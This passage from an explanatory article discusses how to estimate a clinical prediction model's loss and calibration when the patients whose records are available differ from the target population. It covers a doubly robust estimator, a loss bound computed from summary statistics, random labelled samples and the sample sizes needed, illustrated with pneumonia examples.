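- At the source hospital, patients with the same features are equally likely to have a recorded outcome whether or not they have the condition.
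- Patients with the same features have the same risk at both hospitals.

They also assume, as explained earlier, that the labelled source patients include enough of every kind of patient found at the target. The estimator works as follows:

1. Train a classifier to distinguish source from target patients, and use it to estimate w(x), how much more common patients with features x are at the target.
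2. Estimate e(x), the chance that a source patient with features x has a recorded outcome.
3. Use the labelled source patients to estimate m(x), the model's expected loss at x.
4. Average m(x) over the target patients.
5. Add a correction, which is the average over all source patients of (L − m(x)) × w(x)/e(x), where L is the actual loss and unlabelled patients count as zero.

The X-ray clinic, where every patient has a label, illustrates the correction. Suppose step 3 gives the right expected Brier score for younger patients, 0.09, but 0.20 instead of 0.25 for older ones. Step 4 then gives 0.145 for the district. The clinic's 100 older patients each have a weight of 5, and their actual loss averages 0.05 more than step 3 predicted, so step 5 adds 100 × 5 × 0.05/1,000 = 0.025. The total is 0.17, the district's true score.

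If the estimated losses are right, the correction averages to zero even when the weights are wrong. More generally, the remaining bias depends on products of the errors in the fitted models, so it is small when those errors are modest. Fitting the models and calculating the estimate on separate data prevents overfitting from adding bias.

Ulichney and Coston tested the estimator on a database of over 200,000 US intensive-care admissions. The source hospital had a typical mix of patients, while patients at the three target hospitals differed in age, race or ethnicity. In the first experiment, they used real patient features but simulated the outcomes and which labels were recorded, so they knew the true loss.

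The new estimator had the least bias at all three target hospitals. A method that corrected only for differences between hospitals overestimated the loss, and its bias grew as selection depended more strongly on patient features. A method that corrected only for missing labels was roughly accurate when the hospitals had similar patients but not otherwise. The new estimator's advantage was smaller in typical error, which also reflects random variation. By that measure, one of the simpler methods did about as well at two of the hospitals, and the results for the third were too uncertain to rank the methods.

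A second experiment used real laboratory results for four conditions, including signs of heart failure and low blood oxygen. At some hospitals, the new estimator gave a much higher estimate of the loss than methods that ignored differences between patients. But nobody knows the true loss there, so this experiment can't show which method was right.

The first assumption is also doubtful here. Doctors probably order a troponin test because of chest pain or an abnormal heart tracing, but the features included only demographics, admission details and the type of unit. Selection would then depend on the outcome, as in the earlier example of unrecorded chest pain. In further simulations, every method became more biased as the risk for patients with the same features diverged between source and target.

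### Some selection variables and summary statistics

Evaluators often can't get individual records from the target population that include every relevant feature. A census, for example, might provide everyone's age and income but only averages for other variables. Liu and colleagues, who used All of Us as their target population, derive an upper bound on a model's average loss for this situation.

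They divide the variables that drive selection into u, which the evaluator observes in both populations, and u*, which the evaluator observes only in the selected records. The bound is the average over those records of w × φ × loss, where

w = P(u) / P(u | S = 1)

φ = max over u* of P(x, y | u, u*, S = 1) / P(x, y | u, S = 1)

The factor w matches the records to the target on the known variables. The factor φ then weights each record as if everyone in the target with the same u had the value of u* that makes that kind of record most common. If the assumptions hold, the result is at least as high as the true loss, but it can be much higher.

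The X-ray clinic example shows how much higher the bound can be. Suppose age is the only selection variable, the hospital doesn't know individual residents' ages, and the model predicts 0.14 for everyone. No selection variable is known, so w is 1. Pneumonia is most common among older patients, at 50 per cent, and its absence is most common among younger patients, at 90 per cent. The bound uses both figures at once, which gives 0.5 × 0.86² + 0.9 × 0.14² = 0.39. The model's Brier score is 0.12 at the clinic and 0.24 in the district, so the bound correctly indicates a problem but overstates it.

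To find u*, Liu and colleagues look for weights that make the selected records match the target's means or variances. They model the chance of selection as a function of the candidate variables, repeat the calculation on 1,000 resampled data sets, and keep the variables whose coefficients clearly differ from zero.

They tested the method on 30 prediction tasks in All of Us, simulating selection on variables such as income, insurance and age. They kept only tasks in which selection raised the log loss in the target by at least 0.03. When selection followed a nonlinear rule, the bound was valid, within a small tolerance, in 97 per cent of tests, compared with 82 per cent for the best alternative. With a linear rule, the figures were 91 and 80 per cent.

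This comparison favours the bound because the alternatives estimate the loss, and even a good estimate will sometimes be too low. In the nonlinear tests, the bound was too high by 0.06 on average, while the best alternative, inverse probability weighting, was too low by only 0.01. The bound is therefore better for deciding cautiously whether to use a model, and the weighted estimate is better for predicting the model's actual loss.

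Liu and colleagues also tested the bound on naturally selected data, using MIMIC-IV, which holds records from one US hospital, as the sample and All of Us as the target. The tasks were predicting high blood pressure and type 2 diabetes. The bound was close to the true loss, which they could calculate in All of Us, and closer than the alternatives were. They chose both tasks because the loss rose noticeably between the two populations, so the test doesn't show how often the bound would warn unnecessarily.

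The third task was to predict death within eight hours, for which All of Us has no data. The bound indicated that the model would perform worse in the wider population. The researchers support this with earlier findings that mortality models from single hospitals often transfer poorly, but they could not check the size of the performance gap.

The method assumes that features and outcome are independent of selection once u and u* are known, and that the outcome is not one of the unknown selection variables. Pneumonia could therefore affect selection only through other recorded variables. The method would fail in the phone survey, where illness directly affects who answers. With place as the known selection variable, the bound for the group-aware model's Brier score is 0.21, but the true score is 0.29.

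This limitation also matters for the mortality task. The researchers expect a gap partly because hospital records overrepresent sicker patients. But if patients close to death are more likely to be in hospital for reasons the recorded variables don't capture, the bound may be too low. They offer rough checks of their assumptions but acknowledge that an evaluator with only these data can't prove them.

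### A random labelled sample

By determining the outcome for every resident in a random sample, the hospital can answer questions that the other data cannot. In the fever example, one explanation implies that 75 per cent of residents with a fever have pneumonia, and the other implies 25 per cent. X-raying 20 randomly chosen residents with a fever would usually show which is right.

Controlling for the score in this sample can reveal unequal selection ratios. In the earlier phone survey example, 600 townspeople and 600 villagers had a score of 0.24, but 33 per cent of the townspeople and 50 per cent of the villagers had had pneumonia. With Y − R as the metric, T_a is −0.08 for the town and 0.08 for the villages. The same check on the phone answers alone would give zero for both groups.

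This check can miss selection on the outcome alone. In the case-control study of tuberculosis, a score of 0.50 corresponded to a true risk of 1 per cent, but T_a would be zero for every metric because the scores satisfied sufficiency. A calibration curve for each group would show the error.

Controlling for the score can also fail when groups have no scores in common. Among the original 2,000 people surveyed by phone, every townsperson scored 0.38 and every villager 0.24. The evaluation therefore compares each group only with itself and gives a T_a of zero, even though half the people in each place had had pneumonia. Calibration curves would show that the scores are too low by 0.12 in the town and 0.26 in the villages.

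The curves can also help determine how to correct the model. Dividing the odds implied by a score by the observed odds gives an estimate of the selection ratio. For the 1,200 people with a score of 0.24, the estimates are 0.625 in the town and 0.3125 in the villages, which match the true ratios. These estimates show whether one prior correction is enough or each group needs its own. If the ratio also varies with the score, selection probably depended on other features too.

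This interpretation holds only if the model fits the selected data well, which the hospital can check on held-out records. If the model is calibrated on those records but not in the random sample, poor fit is an unlikely cause of the miscalibration. Selection is a plausible explanation, but so is a change in the disease since the hospital collected the records.

### How many cases a score bin needs

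For a bin in which a fraction p of people have the outcome, the 95 per cent margin of error is about 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n). A margin of d therefore requires

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p)/d²

| Outcome rate in the bin | Within 10 points | Within 5 points | Within 2.5 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 35 | 139 | 554 |
| 20% | 62 | 246 | 984 |
| 50% | 97 | 385 | 1,537 |

A hospital that doesn't know a bin's event rate in advance should plan for 385 people per bin to estimate it within 5 percentage points. Pfohl and colleagues use the Wilson interval, which is more reliable for small samples and rates near 0 or 1, but here it gives nearly the same number, 381. Ten bins in each of two groups would take up to 7,700 people.

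If villagers make up a tenth of the district, a simple random sample would need about 38,500 people to include 3,850 villagers. The hospital can avoid needing such a large sample by sampling villagers at a higher rate. Selection then depends on group membership, so it doesn't distort either group's calibration curve, and the hospital can use the known sampling rates to weight any figures for the whole district.

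Large errors take fewer cases to detect. The hospital would need about 135 people with a score of 0.24 from each place to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference between risks of 33 and 50 per cent. For a rare disease, a precision of 5 percentage points may be far too coarse. It would be enough to reject a score of 0.50 when the true risk is 1 per cent, but not to distinguish a risk of 1 per cent from one of 2 per cent.

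The hospital also has to obtain outcomes for nearly everyone it samples. If it phones a new random sample and illness again keeps people from answering, it will get the same 38 and 24 per cent. Even with only 10 per cent of outcomes missing, the true rate among the sampled people could lie anywhere in a 10-percentage-point range, whatever the sample size.

### Which data reveal which mechanism

In the table, we assume that the model is group-aware and fits the selected records well, that the features partly predict the outcome, and that the groups have the same true risk at each X. Where only the selected records are available, the table combines calibration checks with controlling for X.

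| Arrows into S | Selected records only | Unlabelled target data | Summary statistics and some selection variables | Labelled sample, controlling for R | Labelled sample, calibration curves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | Missed | Change usually detected, cause unclear | Loss bounded if the variables are recorded | No error in the scores to detect | No error in the scores to detect |
| A | Missed | Change usually detected, cause unclear | Loss bounded if the group is recorded | No error in the scores to detect | No error in the scores to detect |
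| Y | Missed | Change usually detected, cause unclear | Can be missed, because the bound may be too low | Missed | Detected |
| Y and A | Falsely reported as a real group difference | Change usually detected, cause unclear | Can be missed, because the bound may be too low | Detected if the groups have scores in common | Detected |
| Y and X | Missed | Change usually detected, cause unclear | Can be missed, because the bound may be too low | Detected only if groups with the same score differ in X | Detected |
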